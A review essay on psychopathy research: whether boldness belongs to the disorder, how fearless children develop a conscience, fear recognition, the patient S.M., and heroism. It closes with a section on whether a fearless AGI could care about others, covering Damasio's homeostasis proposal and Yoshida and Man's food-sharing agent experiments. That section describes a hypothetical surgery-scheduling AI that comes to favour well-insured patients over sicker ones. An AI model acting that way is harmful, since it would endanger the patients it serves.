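Weiss, Crowe and colleagues later ran a larger test in *Examining hypothesized interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing problems*, using PPI scores from about 1,500 offenders in prisons and court-ordered drug treatment. The team included Miller and Lynam from one side of the dispute and Lilienfeld and Watts from the other, so one side's preferences are unlikely to explain the result. The data came from the same project as Murphy's and as the study by Poythress and colleagues that sorted offenders into four groups, so the three studies are not independent evidence.

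Weiss and colleagues combined six measures of antisocial behavior into one score and two measures of alcohol and drug problems into another. They also had FBI arrest records for about 1,000 people, covering a little over two years on average. They tested whether fearless dominance was more harmful at very high levels or in people with high self-centered impulsivity.

A test for a curved relationship depends on ranking the most extreme people correctly, and ordinary questionnaire scoring can misrank them. Someone who *always* wants to go to parties may disagree with "I sometimes like to go to parties", and ordinary scoring would count this as a sign of shyness. Weiss and colleagues used a method that allows for such answers.

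Fearless dominance and impulsivity did not interact significantly for any outcome. For antisocial behavior, the estimated effect of fearless dominance was .053 + .005 × impulsivity, with all scores in standard deviations. One extra standard deviation of fearless dominance was associated with an increase in antisocial behavior of .053 in a person of average impulsivity and only slightly more, .063, in a person two standard deviations above average. For alcohol and drug problems, the estimated interaction was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Bolder offenders had fewer such problems, and the difference was, if anything, larger among the impulsive ones.

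The simple correlation between boldness and antisocial behavior was slightly negative (−.08), but when Weiss and colleagues compared people with similar impulsivity, the bolder ones were slightly more antisocial. Bold offenders in this sample tended to be less impulsive than others, which made them look better behaved in the simple correlation. So boldness may add a little harm, but it does not seem to strengthen the effect of impulsivity.

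They also did not find that extreme boldness was especially harmful. The link between the PPI's fearlessness subscale and both antisocial behavior and substance use weakened at high levels of fearlessness, the opposite of what Blonigen proposed. Self-centered impulsivity did have a stronger link with antisocial behavior at high levels.

Sample size is unlikely to explain the lack of an interaction, because Weiss and colleagues estimated that they had a 96 percent chance of detecting even a small one of about .10. Crowe, Weiss and colleagues tested the same two ideas again in a 2020 paper whose title states their conclusion: *Fearless Dominance/Boldness is not strongly related to externalizing behaviors*.

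The arrest records are less informative. Even self-centered impulsivity, which strongly predicted antisocial behavior in the same people, did not predict later arrests, so the lack of an effect for boldness is only weak evidence that boldness does not predict harm. Arrests are also a poor measure of harm here because boldness is supposed to help people avoid them.

Weiss and colleagues list three studies that found the predicted interaction, in which fearless dominance was associated with worse outcomes among people high in self-centered impulsivity. The outcomes were planned, predatory aggression in psychiatric patients at a secure hospital; failure to complete or benefit from treatment in a program for violent partners; and approval of sexually predatory tactics. These outcomes depend more on calculation or a pleasant front than on a bad temper, so boldness could plausibly matter more for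 them. But researchers have tested many outcomes, and a few positive results would be likely by chance.

Berg and colleagues object that Vize's and Gatner's teams looked only at harmful outcomes such as crime. But defenders of boldness had themselves suggested that it might become harmful when combined with other traits. The defenders' better argument is that researchers have studied the wrong kinds of harm. Weiss and colleagues did not measure fraud, manipulation or seduction for gain, and they agree that boldness might matter more for these. They also left the PPI's Coldheartedness scale out of their main analyses, so they did not directly test whether boldness makes cold people more dangerous.

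### How clinicians and researchers picture a psychopath

Berg and colleagues asked 228 clinical psychologists, researchers and graduate students in the field whether a bold person seems more psychopathic. Each participant read seven short descriptions of a fictional man called John, which gave him one, two or all three of the triarchic traits. In the bold version, he was charming, a born leader, calm under pressure and fond of physical risks. Participants rated how closely each John resembled a classic psychopath and people with several other disorders, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

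| John's traits | Resemblance to classic psychopathy | Resemblance to antisocial personality disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| Disinhibited | 2.16 | 2.49 |
| Mean | 3.34 | 2.86 |
| Bold and disinhibited | 3.00 | 2.41 |
| Bold and mean | 3.73 | 2.73 |
| Disinhibited and mean | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Bold, disinhibited and mean | 3.98 | 3.18 |

Boldness made John seem more psychopathic regardless of his other traits. Even when he was already mean and disinhibited, it raised his psychopathy rating by about half a point (d = .60). It did not make him seem more like someone with antisocial personality disorder. These professionals therefore distinguished the two conditions much as Venables and colleagues would expect.

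Meanness mattered most, which fits the critics' view that it is the core of the disorder. But the ratings fit poorly with their claim that disinhibition is more central than boldness. Adding disinhibition to a mean John raised the rating by only 0.16, while adding boldness raised it by 0.39.

The ratings do not clearly support the idea that boldness is especially sinister when combined with meanness. Boldness raised the rating by 0.84 when John was otherwise only disinhibited, but by 0.39 when he was otherwise only mean. Perhaps a mean John already seemed so psychopathic that adding boldness made less difference.

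Everyone in the survey read all seven descriptions, so participants may have given higher ratings simply because John had more striking traits. Berg and colleagues reply that the extra traits barely raised his resemblance to some other disorders, such as histrionic personality disorder. Changing the order of the descriptions also made little difference. The survey described only one character, a man, so the results may not apply to women, for whom boldness was less relevant in Murphy's data.

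Three-quarters of the participants had never published on psychopathy, but when Berg and colleagues looked only at those who had, the results for psychopathy were almost the same. Participants who did better on a test of facts about psychopathy considered boldness somewhat more relevant (r = .23), but the test was not very reliable, and scores were unrelated to how much participants thought they knew.

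Miller, Lamkin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a 2016 survey. They showed clinical psychologists a five-factor personality profile for each triarchic trait, and the psychologists thought the bold profile resembled psychopathy less than the mean and disinhibited profiles did. Berg and colleagues point out that this survey presented each trait by itself, whereas they think boldness matters in combination with the others. That explains only part of the disagreement, because in their own survey boldness alone seemed about as psychopathic as disinhibition alone. The word "charming" in their survey may have made the difference, since it is a textbook sign of psychopathy and does not appear in a five-factor profile.

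Other groups tend to agree with Berg's participants. Swedish forensic workers described the typical psychopath as dominant, adventurous and emotionally stable, and American jurors associated psychopathy with boldness as well as lack of remorse. Crego and Widiger had members of the public rate Cleckley's fifteen patients from his case histories. Superficial charm was among the most prominent traits, averaging 4.15 out of 5, and the raters also found the patients assertive and low in anxiety. These ratings are useful evidence that Cleckley's cases fit his general description, but they cannot show that his patients were typical psychopaths.

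People's idea of mental health includes boldness too. Weiss and colleagues cite research by Bleidorn and others that linked fearless dominance to a closer resemblance to a "healthy personality". A charming, steady person therefore looks healthy until we learn that he is also cruel, and then the same charm makes him look more like a psychopath. The raters' impressions show how people use the word "psychopath", but they don't show whether cruel people are often charming.

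### What data can settle and what is a choice

The two camps now mostly agree on the main findings. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam all co-authored the study by Weiss and colleagues, but Lilienfeld and Miller have drawn different conclusions about what psychopathy is.

Weiss and colleagues explain that supporters and critics of including boldness in psychopathy use different standards to judge whether a trait belongs. Supporters think a trait should appear in the classic descriptions, correlate with scores on good questionnaires, help to hide a person's faults, have some link with bad outcomes and be useful to clinicians. Some of them also regard crime as a result of psychopathy, not a part of it, so a trait that does not predict crime can still belong. Critics give most weight to bad outcomes. They respect the classic descriptions only so far as the traits in them have effects that matter,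 and see no reason for a modern definition to stay faithful to Cleckley.

These standards suit different purposes, and no correlation can determine which one to adopt. A parole board that wants to predict who will commit another assault has little use for a boldness score and may do better with a measure of meanness and disinhibition. A historian of psychiatry, or a clinician who wants to recognize the kind of patient Cleckley described, would lose something important by leaving boldness out. One solution is to report the three traits separately and let readers combine them as they need.

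A shared definition would still matter for research on fear. If people with high PPI totals show weak fear, this may be partly because fearlessness counts toward the total. To test Lykken's hypothesis, researchers would have to select people for callousness, dishonesty and irresponsibility, and measure their fear separately.

The claim that boldness masks antisocial tendencies can be tested, and both sides accept that it bears on the dispute. The critics themselves list hiding such tendencies as one way a trait could prove relevant. Yet Weiss and colleagues could find no systematic test of the claim. Researchers could test it by recruiting people who are equally mean and disinhibited but differ in boldness, and having them try to talk strangers into a bad bargain. If the bolder participants were more persuasive and the strangers they dealt with lost more money, boldness would be contributing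 to harm in the way it seemed to in Cleckley's patients.

Researchers could run another test in prisons. Clinicians would interview offenders and estimate each one's risk of reoffending, and the researchers would then follow them after release. If clinicians consistently underestimated the risk from bold offenders, a measure of boldness would be useful even though it does not predict crime, because it would identify the people whose manner is most likely to mislead an interviewer.

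## Can people with little fear care about others?

The very weak link between fearless dominance and empathy is only indirect evidence about whether fearless people are cold, so it helps to consider how people come to care about others. This might depend on fear in two ways. Children may need to feel uneasy about doing wrong to develop a conscience, and people may need some experience of fear to recognize it in others and want to help.

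One of these ideas could be right and the other wrong. A fearless girl might learn to follow every rule at school and still feel nothing when a classmate is terrified. Or she might comfort the classmate but still steal from her.

### Two routes to a conscience

Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist at the University of Iowa, has followed several groups of young children to see how they acquire a conscience. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) describes the main methods. To study guilt, an experimenter hands a child an object rigged to fall apart, explains how special it is and gets the child to promise to be careful. When it breaks, the experimenter shows mild regret and waits for a minute before bringing in an intact copy and reassuring the child. Coders later score how much the child looked away, tensed up, got upset or apologized.

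The researchers study conduct by leaving a child alone with attractive toys that the mother has forbidden, or with a game that is almost impossible to win without cheating. They measure fearfulness by watching how the child reacts to strange people and objects.

Fearful toddlers showed more guilt after the mishaps. They also followed rules better when alone, partly because breaking a rule made them more anxious. Lykken supposed much the same about ordinary children. However, the ability to deliberately hold back an impulse, which psychologists call effortful control, was more strongly linked to good conduct than fearfulness was.

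Kochanska thought that fearless children could develop a conscience too, but that they needed a different motive for behaving well. Gentle discipline makes a fearful child just uneasy enough to take in the lesson, but it may not bother a fearless child at all. A parent who shouts and threatens until he finally reacts will probably make him angry and resentful. Kochanska reasoned that a close relationship could provide the motive instead. A child who enjoys his mother's company and trusts her may want to do what she asks.

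Kochanska (1995), in *Children's Temperament, Mothers' Discipline, and Security of Attachment*, tested this with 103 children aged 26 to 41 months. Among the more fearful children, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had internalized the rules more. Among the more fearless children, internalization depended instead on secure attachment, a child's confidence that the mother will be there when needed.

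*Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (Kochanska, 1997) reports a follow-up of 99 of the children at age 4 and 90 at age 5. *Conscience grows on temperamental ground* (Bower, 1997) describes some of the tests. Each child had three minutes alone to guess which animals lay under pieces of cloth. They were allowed to feel with one finger but not to peek. The children also had to solve moral dilemmas, such as whether to ignore a bully or help his victim. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in the fearful children at age 4. In the fearless children, secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted this at both ages.

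In 2000 Fowles and Kochanska got similar results using skin conductance to measure temperament. Gentle discipline predicted conscience in children who sweated readily in response to emotional material, and secure attachment predicted it in those who did not. This measure is useful because weak sweating is also the most consistent sign of low fear in research on psychopathic adults.

The pattern has limits. In *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007) studied two more groups of just over 100 families each. In both groups, fearless children did better if they had a good relationship with their mother. One group also included fathers, and a good relationship with the father had no such effect. The results held only for temperament and parenting measured in the child's second year. In *The Development of Early Conscience Among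 a Sample of Children*, Semel (2004) found partial support for Kochanska's account in preschoolers exposed to domestic violence, whose homes were presumably much less calm than those of most volunteers.

University of Iowa researchers later recruited 200 Midwestern families and relied entirely on observed behavior. When the children were 16 months old, an experimenter put on four odd masks in turn while coders rated the child's fear. At age 3 the researchers observed how warmly and cooperatively each child got on with each parent, and at 4½ they recorded how often the child broke rules when alone.

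Fearlessness on its own did not predict rule-breaking. But fearless children broke fewer rules the better they got on with their mothers, while for fearful children this made no clear difference. Fearless children broke more rules than fearful ones when the relationship was poor, and fewer when it was good. The relationship with the father did not have this effect.

These results are encouraging for the parents of fearless children, and they don't fit well with the idea that a conscience develops mainly from fear. Lykken would have expected the fearless children to break more rules on average. But these children were only less fearful than other toddlers from mostly untroubled homes, so probably few were as extreme as the children Lykken had in mind. Temperamental fearfulness also changes a good deal in the early years, with correlations of only about .2 to .4 between assessments.

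The cause is uncertain too. Parents find it easier to be warm toward an agreeable child, and a kind mother also passes on genes that could affect her child's conscience. Kochanska and her colleagues adjusted some of their analyses for how defiant the children were, but such adjustments can't rule out every shared cause. Only an experiment that helped some parents, but not others, build a closer relationship with their child could show that closeness itself improves a fearless child's conscience.

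Finally, most of the tests measured guilt and obedience. A child who leaves the forbidden toys alone may be thinking of his mother's wishes, which is a narrow kind of concern for another person. The dilemma about the bully comes closer to measuring sympathy, but a child may know the right answer and still not act on it.

*Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* connects this research more directly with psychopathy. Children aged 3 to 6 with warmer parents had a stronger conscience a year later, and those with a stronger conscience had fewer psychopathic traits the year after that. Warmth seemed to help conscience most in less fearful children, but that difference was only marginally significant. At every level of fearfulness, warmth predicted a stronger conscience and, through it, fewer psychopathic traits, so fearful children may need affection too.

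### Pride in place of fear

Lykken also thought that good parents could bring up a fearless child successfully, and he gave pride a special role in this. Costello, Unterberger and colleagues (2018) explain his reasoning in *Psychopathy and Pride*. Warm, rewarding parents help a child see himself as good and capable. He then has a reason to behave well, because cheating or bullying would spoil a self-image he enjoys. Unlike guilt, which makes people feel bad about what they have done wrong, pride makes them feel good about what they have done right, so a child could respond to it even if threats had little effect on him.

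The theory explains how a fearless boy might grow up to be honest, or even a hero. Whether it explains how he might come to care about people is less clear. He could return a lost wallet because he thinks of himself as honest, without thinking about its owner. If he took pride in being tough or clever instead, that pride could make him worse. A lot therefore depends on what his parents teach him to be proud of.

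Costello and colleagues tested the idea with 339 American adults recruited online. The participants completed the PPI and questionnaires about pride, their parents, their leadership style, and their heroic and antisocial acts. The researchers distinguished authentic pride, which comes from effort and achievement, from hubristic pride, a general sense of superiority. They predicted that bold people would be less antisocial and more heroic if they had authentic pride or remembered being praised and encouraged as children.

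Most of the expected effects did not appear. Authentic pride did not weaken the relation between boldness and antisocial behavior, which was, if anything, slightly stronger among people with more of this pride. Neither pride nor good parenting changed the relation between boldness and heroism, and good parenting did not affect the results for leadership either.

One prediction did succeed. Boldness was more strongly linked to an inspiring leadership style among people who thought well of themselves. The result appeared on two questionnaires, one about pride and the other about self-esteem, but these correlated .85, so they are close to a single piece of evidence. The authentic pride scale did not give the same result. People were also describing their own leadership, so those with a high opinion of themselves may just have described it more favorably.

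Costello and colleagues also found that bold people tend to be proud. Fearless dominance correlated .62 with authentic pride, so the study included few people who were very bold but lacked such pride. Lykken would have expected those people to get into trouble. The pride seems to come more from social confidence and calm than from fearlessness. It correlated .64 with the PPI's social influence subscale and .60 with stress immunity, but only .13 with the fearlessness subscale.

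This study was a fairly weak test of Lykken's account of childhood. Adults who are pleased with themselves may remember their parents as kinder than they were, and few of the volunteers had probably been too difficult for ordinary parents to manage. Still, the study doesn't support the most important claim here, that pride keeps fearless people from harming others. Kochanska's evidence for the importance of a close early relationship is considerably better, because she observed parents and children directly and later assessed how the children behaved.

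### When affection is missing too

A warm relationship can make up for a lack of fear only if the child enjoys it. In 2019 Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner based their Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model of callous-unemotional traits on this idea. Callous-unemotional traits is the usual name for low guilt and lack of empathy in children, and affiliative reward is the pleasure people get from closeness to others.

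In this model, low fear makes it harder for children to learn from punishment, or from other people's anger and distress, that they are doing harm. Children low in affiliation seek out and enjoy company less, so they have fewer chances to develop sympathy. Either trait alone is a risk, and a child with both lacks the two usual reasons to treat people well. A fearless but affectionate child still has a reason not to hurt people he likes, and an aloof but timid child may hold back because he fears a scolding.

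The model could explain why so many fearless children turn out well, and why boldness and meanness are only slightly correlated. Like the triarchic model, it is meant to explain coldness as well as recklessness. A strong form of the model implies that low fear makes a child callous only if the child also gets little pleasure from being close to people.

Broussard, Vogel and colleagues (2026) review the earlier evidence in *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning*. In 2016 Waller and colleagues found that adopted children who had shown little fear and little affiliation at 18 months were rated more callous by their adoptive mothers at 27 months. Adoption studies are helpful here because the parents raising the children did not pass on their genes to them. Domínguez-Álvarez and colleagues got similar results over a year with Spanish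 preschoolers. A few studies have also found that the combination of low fear and low affiliation predicts callousness beyond what each predicts separately. However, most tests covered only a year or two and relied on questionnaires, often with the same parent describing both the child's temperament and callousness.

Broussard, Waller, Wagner and colleagues ran a stricter test with 978 children from poor rural areas of North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Researchers visited repeatedly when the children were between 6 months and 4 years old, and recorded how they reacted to frightening masks and unfamiliar people, how sociable and cheerful they were, and other traits such as persistence and irritability. At age 7, a parent or other caregiver rated each child's callousness.

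The analysis used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first divide the children by cheerfulness at age 2, then divide the less cheerful ones by fear. The method can therefore detect combinations of traits that matter without anyone specifying them in advance. The researchers fitted the model to three-quarters of the children and tested it on the rest.

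All 39 temperament measures together explained only 2 percent of the variation in callousness, and none of the fear measures was among the ten best predictors. In a separate regression, children one standard deviation lower in affiliation scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in callousness, or about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 72. The estimate for low fear was 0.04 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

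If low fear and low affiliation together were a major cause of callousness, a method designed to find combinations should have predicted it better. But many of the measures were single ratings by a visitor, and some did not separate the two traits. A toddler who avoided the examiner might have been uninterested in people or afraid of them. The tests with masks and strangers also measured fear of novelty, which may have little to do with how a child reacts to punishment or an angry face. The study is strong evidence against using such ratings to predict which children will become callous, and moderate evidence against the theory.

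Other studies of children suggest that callousness and fearlessness often occur separately. *Psychopathic Personality Works Better than CU Traits for Predicting Fearlessness* compared groups of children with conduct problems. The group with a wider set of psychopathic traits was more fearless than the callous group, both at the start and two years later. Gao, Guariguata and Kofler (2025), in *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood*, describe growing evidence that some callous children are highly anxious, much like Karpman's secondary psychopaths. Something other than low fear must have made these children callous.

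### Fear in other people's faces

Even a child with a well-trained conscience may need something more to care about a particular person in trouble. The American psychologist Abigail Marsh argues that people use their own capacity for fear to understand fear in others. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A frightened face is a plea for help or mercy, and most people find it upsetting to see one.
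2. To grasp what the other person is feeling, the brain uses some of the same systems that produce fear in oneself, including the amygdala.
3. In people who hardly feel fear, these systems respond weakly.
4. Such people are therefore slow to recognize fear in others, and it does little to stop them from hurting someone or to make them help.

The psychologist James Blair similarly argued that children learn to control their aggression partly because they find their victims' distress unpleasant. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* also suggests that fearless children notice other people's fear less and so have trouble learning empathy and guilt. If so, the two ways in which concern might depend on fear would be connected, because poor recognition of fear would also hold back moral learning.

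Marsh has found that young people with psychopathic traits report less fear and also respond differently to fear in others. In 2008 she, Blair and colleagues scanned the brains of 36 children and adolescents as they looked at faces. Twelve had callous traits and serious behavior problems, twelve had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and twelve had no diagnosis. The amygdala responded less to frightened faces in the callous group than in the other two groups, but its response to angry and neutral faces was not reduced.

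The same year, Marsh and Blair reported in a meta-analysis of 20 studies that antisocial people were worse than others at identifying frightened expressions in particular. In 2012, Marsh and Elise Cardinale reported that adults with higher psychopathy scores were worse at judging which remarks would frighten someone, and considered it more acceptable to make such remarks. The finding about acceptability is more relevant to concern for others than most, because it is about what people think they may do to others.

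Marsh then looked at people who seem unusually caring. In 2014 she and her colleagues compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 who had not. The operation is painful and somewhat risky, and the donors could expect little in return. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. They were also somewhat better at recognizing those faces.

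Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, similarly place psychopaths and extreme altruists at opposite ends of a range from selfish to selfless, with muted emotional processing in psychopaths and enhanced processing in altruists. The evidence for this symmetry is limited. The donor study compared two small groups on several measures, and earlier results on the amygdala in psychopathy have been very inconsistent. Marsh also scanned the donors after they had given a kidney, and donating may have changed how they react to people in distress.

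A more basic problem is that the donors' strong reaction to other people's fear does not show that they were more easily frightened themselves. If anything, people who volunteer for surgery they don't need might be less afraid of pain than most. To connect the donors' own fear to their altruism, Marsh would need to show that people who feel more fear also respond more to it in others, and that this is why they help.

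### Psychopathic offenders who recognize fear

The reaction-time results of the 2024 study *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* showed no special problem with fear. The study also tested Marsh's claim about recognition in several other ways. It compared 65 men in German prisons for violent crimes with 60 people of about the same age and ability. In one task, a neutral face changed into an emotional one in 51 steps, a quarter of a second apart, and participants pressed a key as soon as they saw any emotion. If psychopathic men are slow to recognize fear, they should have pressed the key later, when the frightened face was more intense.

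Men with higher PCL-R scores did not need to see more intense fear to recognize it (the correlation was .01). In another task, everyone named the emotion in faces that blended two expressions. Psychopathic men were no less likely than other offenders to see fear in a face that was half frightened and half happy. The offenders as a group differed from the comparison group mainly in seeing anger more often when a face was half angry and half happy (d = .44).

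The study matched the offenders and the comparison group on reasoning ability, which earlier research had seldom done. Olderbak and colleagues found in 2018 that psychopathic men did worse at reading expressions only because they had lower general mental ability, so some of the earlier evidence for a problem with fear may have reflected this difference in ability.

However, few of the men counted as psychopathic, even with a lower PCL-R cutoff than the usual North American one. Only 63 men did the task with the changing faces, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.24 to .26. A large problem with recognizing fear is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

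Recognizing that someone is afraid is also different from being troubled by it. A psychopath who robs people has to know when a victim is frightened enough to hand over the money, even if the fear doesn't trouble him. The German experiments measured how well people found and labeled expressions, not how they felt about them. Marsh's theory could still hold in a weaker form, in which psychopathic people see that someone is afraid but are not moved by it. But then a failure to recognize fear would no longer explain their coldness.

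Attention may explain some of the conflicting results. Mark Dadds and colleagues found that boys with psychopathic traits looked less at people's eyes, the most informative part of a frightened face. When told to look at the eyes, the boys recognized fear about as well as others did. This suggests that they had trouble recognizing fear because of where they looked, not because they couldn't understand an emotion they rarely felt. Newman similarly holds that psychopathic people can react to danger but often fail to notice it.

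### S.M.

The most direct way to find out whether caring about others requires fear is to study someone who has almost no fear. The best-known example is an American woman whom researchers call S.M. She has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that has destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain.

In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described their attempts to frighten her. They took her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, which she had always said she hated. She held a snake, seemed fascinated by it, and repeatedly asked to touch larger and more dangerous ones. In a haunted house, she walked ahead of the other visitors and startled an actor by poking him in the head. Horror films did not scare her, although other films made her laugh or feel disgusted. A man had once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked through the same park the next day.

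She can still feel fear in some circumstances. In 2013 Feinstein's group asked her to inhale air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation, and she panicked. Her brain can evidently produce terror in response to signals from inside her body, but external dangers do not trigger it.

S.M.'s case partly supports Marsh. In 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she had great difficulty recognizing fear in faces but identified most other emotions well. In 2005 they found that she hardly looked at people's eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fear normally, but the problem came back when they stopped reminding her. So S.M. can tell when someone else is afraid, even though she almost never feels fear herself. The amygdala may be important for recognizing fear mainly because it directs attention to the eyes.

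S.M. feels very little fear but doesn't seem callous, which suggests that weak fear isn't enough to make a person callous. In 2006 Daniel Tranel and colleagues had her interviewed by two clinical psychologists who didn't know about her brain damage. The psychologists found her emotions largely normal, though she described terrible experiences with surprisingly little distress. They saw her as a survivor, and even as heroic. Lilienfeld, Tranel and colleagues assessed her for psychopathic features in 2018 and concluded that she lacked the emotional coldness central to the disorder.

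A single case, if accurately observed, can disprove a claim that something always happens. S.M. is good evidence that an adult can lose nearly all fear of external danger and still be warm toward people. It is also hard to blame callousness on a faulty amygdala alone if someone without a working amygdala is not callous.

We can learn much less from her about childhood. Her disease probably destroyed the amygdala gradually, and she remembers being afraid of the dark and of a large dog when she was young. She may have had enough fear in her first years to learn from punishment and develop a conscience, which she kept after losing the fear. A person whose fear was weak from birth might turn out differently.

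One case also can't show how common such an outcome is. Most people with weak fear have an intact amygdala, and S.M. has lived through poverty and violence that may have shaped her character as much as her illness did. A group of people who lost their fear at different ages would be better evidence, but the disease is so rare that researchers may never find enough of them.

### Boldness and heroism

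Rescuing someone from a fire requires noticing that they are in danger and disregarding the danger to oneself. A bold person should find the second easier. This is why Lykken thought heroes and psychopaths might have the same temperament.

Costello and colleagues measured everyday heroism with a questionnaire about 30 common acts, such as trying to break up a fight or helping a stranger in emotional distress. People higher in fearless dominance reported more of these acts (r = .31). Someone one standard deviation above average on that trait would be expected to score about 3 points above the average heroism score of 11.6. The fearlessness subscale alone correlated .26 with heroism, so the result does not depend only on social confidence. Self-centered impulsivity and coldheartedness were not clearly related to heroism.

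This agrees with earlier work. In 2013 Smith, Lilienfeld and colleagues studied students and members of the public and found that fearless dominance was the psychopathic trait most closely related to heroic acts. Bolder US presidents were also more likely to have been war heroes. In the 1980s Stanley Rachman and colleagues tested British bomb-disposal experts under the threat of electric shock. Those with medals for bravery had slower heartbeats than equally experienced colleagues without medals. That result is valuable because it relies on bodily reactions and an outside judgment of courage, although the groups were small.

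There is fair evidence that bold people do more of the brave things that help others, but this doesn't show that they care more. The questionnaire records what people have done, not why, and someone might step in to break up a fight because he enjoys fights. Bold people may also spend more time in places where fights break out, and so have more chances to act. In Costello's sample, people who reported more heroic acts also reported more antisocial ones (r = .23), as one would expect if both partly reflect a readiness to take risks.

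Fearless dominance also went with slightly less guilt in the same people. It correlated −.24 with how bad they expected to feel about doing something wrong in private, and −.16 with their wish to make amends. For coldheartedness, the correlations were −.56 and −.50. Bold people thus seem a little less troubled by their own wrongdoing than others, but much more troubled than cold people.

Marsh's kidney donors responded more than other people to signs of fear, which may seem to contradict all this. Costello and colleagues suggest that heroic rescue and kidney donation make different demands on people. Someone who runs into a burning building has to act at once, and fear could stop him, whereas a donor has months to think, and sympathy for the patient can gradually outweigh a fear of surgery. A person can also be sensitive to other people's fear while feeling little of their own, which might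 be the best combination for a rescuer.

Researchers could test whether bold rescuers act from concern or from a taste for risk by comparing people who were present at the same emergencies and either stepped in or stood by. They would need to measure boldness and empathy separately and ask what each person noticed and felt at the time. If bold people with little empathy helped as often as those with a lot, heroism would be poor evidence of caring. Researchers could also check how the same people behave when help is tedious instead of dangerous, such as sitting with a sick neighbor, where fearlessness is no advantage.

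## Would caring survive in an AGI built without fear?

S.M. stayed warm toward people after losing almost all her fear of external threats, but she had a human body, a childhood and probably some early experience of fright. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, might have none of these. If concern for others develops from fear, an AGI built without fear could turn out much like a psychopath, but if it can develop independently, designers could build a fearless AGI that still cares about others.

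*"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, a philosophy paper, examines the popular idea that AI systems resemble psychopaths because they reason well but lack moral emotions. It also notes a disagreement about building robots with emotions as a remedy. Some writers think this would be pointless, while Adolphs and Anderson think it is possible in principle, though still science fiction.

### A machine with nothing to lose

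The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and several colleagues think that a machine needs something of its own to protect before it can care about anyone. They start from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its internal conditions within survivable limits. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) objected that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They proposed machines that would try to preserve themselves, as living things do, and would sense how they were faring through some equivalent of feelings.

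Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, applied this idea to empathy. The team, which included Man and Damasio, thinks that existing work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize emotions and act out suitable responses, which encourages sociopathic behavior. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Feelings arise in creatures that have to keep a fragile body going.
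2. A machine with nothing to keep going has no such feelings. It can work out that a person is in distress without minding.
3. Human sociopaths also understand other people's distress without minding it, and this understanding does not stop them from doing harm.
4. A machine that was vulnerable itself could have something like distress, and so could share someone else's.
5. It would then avoid hurting people, because their pain would be bad for it too.

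In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, where Damasio works, Crable describes how this might be done. Programmers could have an AI treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Crable imagines a program that schedules surgery and begins to favor patients with generous insurance over sicker ones. Under Damasio's proposal, making a very sick patient wait would damage the program's own "health".

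A machine can protect a variable without having fear, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without dreading the cold. But a machine that foresaw damage to its "health" and acted to prevent it would have something that functions much like fear. Crable points out that human sociopaths at least worry about what might happen to them, whereas an AI has no pain or fear of death to hold it back. On this view, an AI without any vulnerability could be worse than a psychopath.

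Psychopathic people have fragile bodies, feel pain and usually want to stay alive, so vulnerability does not guarantee concern for others. This makes the argument's step from being vulnerable to caring about the vulnerability of others doubtful. S.M. is less of a problem for Damasio than for theories based on fear, because she still has a body to protect and can panic when she seems to be suffocating.

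### Testing the step from one's own distress to another's

Kingson Man later tested this step with Naoto Yoshida. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to repeat the ones that earn it reward. Each program, or agent, had an energy level to maintain. Its drive, D, was a measure of how far it was from the state it preferred, and its reward depended on how much the drive fell:

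Reward = β × (D before − D after)

Here β is just a positive constant that sets the size of the reward.

The simplest experiment was modeled on capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent had food, and at each step it could either eat or pass food to its partner, which could do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy had a 10 percent chance of becoming low at each step, and only food could restore it. The run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

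An agent that minds only its own energy has no reason to share here, since passing food always leaves it at risk of running low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food:

- One had only its own drive.
- One could also see whether its partner's energy was low.
- One could not see this, but half of the partner's drive counted toward its own, so that D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).
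- One had both the sight and the shared drive.

In the formula, an agent's drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.0 when it was low. A hungry partner therefore added about 1.5 to the drive of an agent with the shared term. The two versions with this term learned to pass food, and both agents survived for a long time. The version that could see its partner's hunger but lacked the term hardly helped. Seeing the partner's hunger was useful once an agent had a motive to help, because the agent could then pass food when its partner needed it instead of constantly.

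In another experiment, both agents could move and gather food. Either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, so each had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. Yet they learned to help each other only when they shared a drive. This is weak evidence against the hope that mutual dependence would be enough, because accidents happened only about once in 2,000 steps and the agents may have failed to learn that helping would benefit them later.

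Yoshida and Man also tried a more realistic version, where an agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression (a set of five numbers). Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the agent could learn from its own case which expressions matched which energy levels. It then had to carry food along a short track to a trapped partner. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived, over 20 runs of each version.

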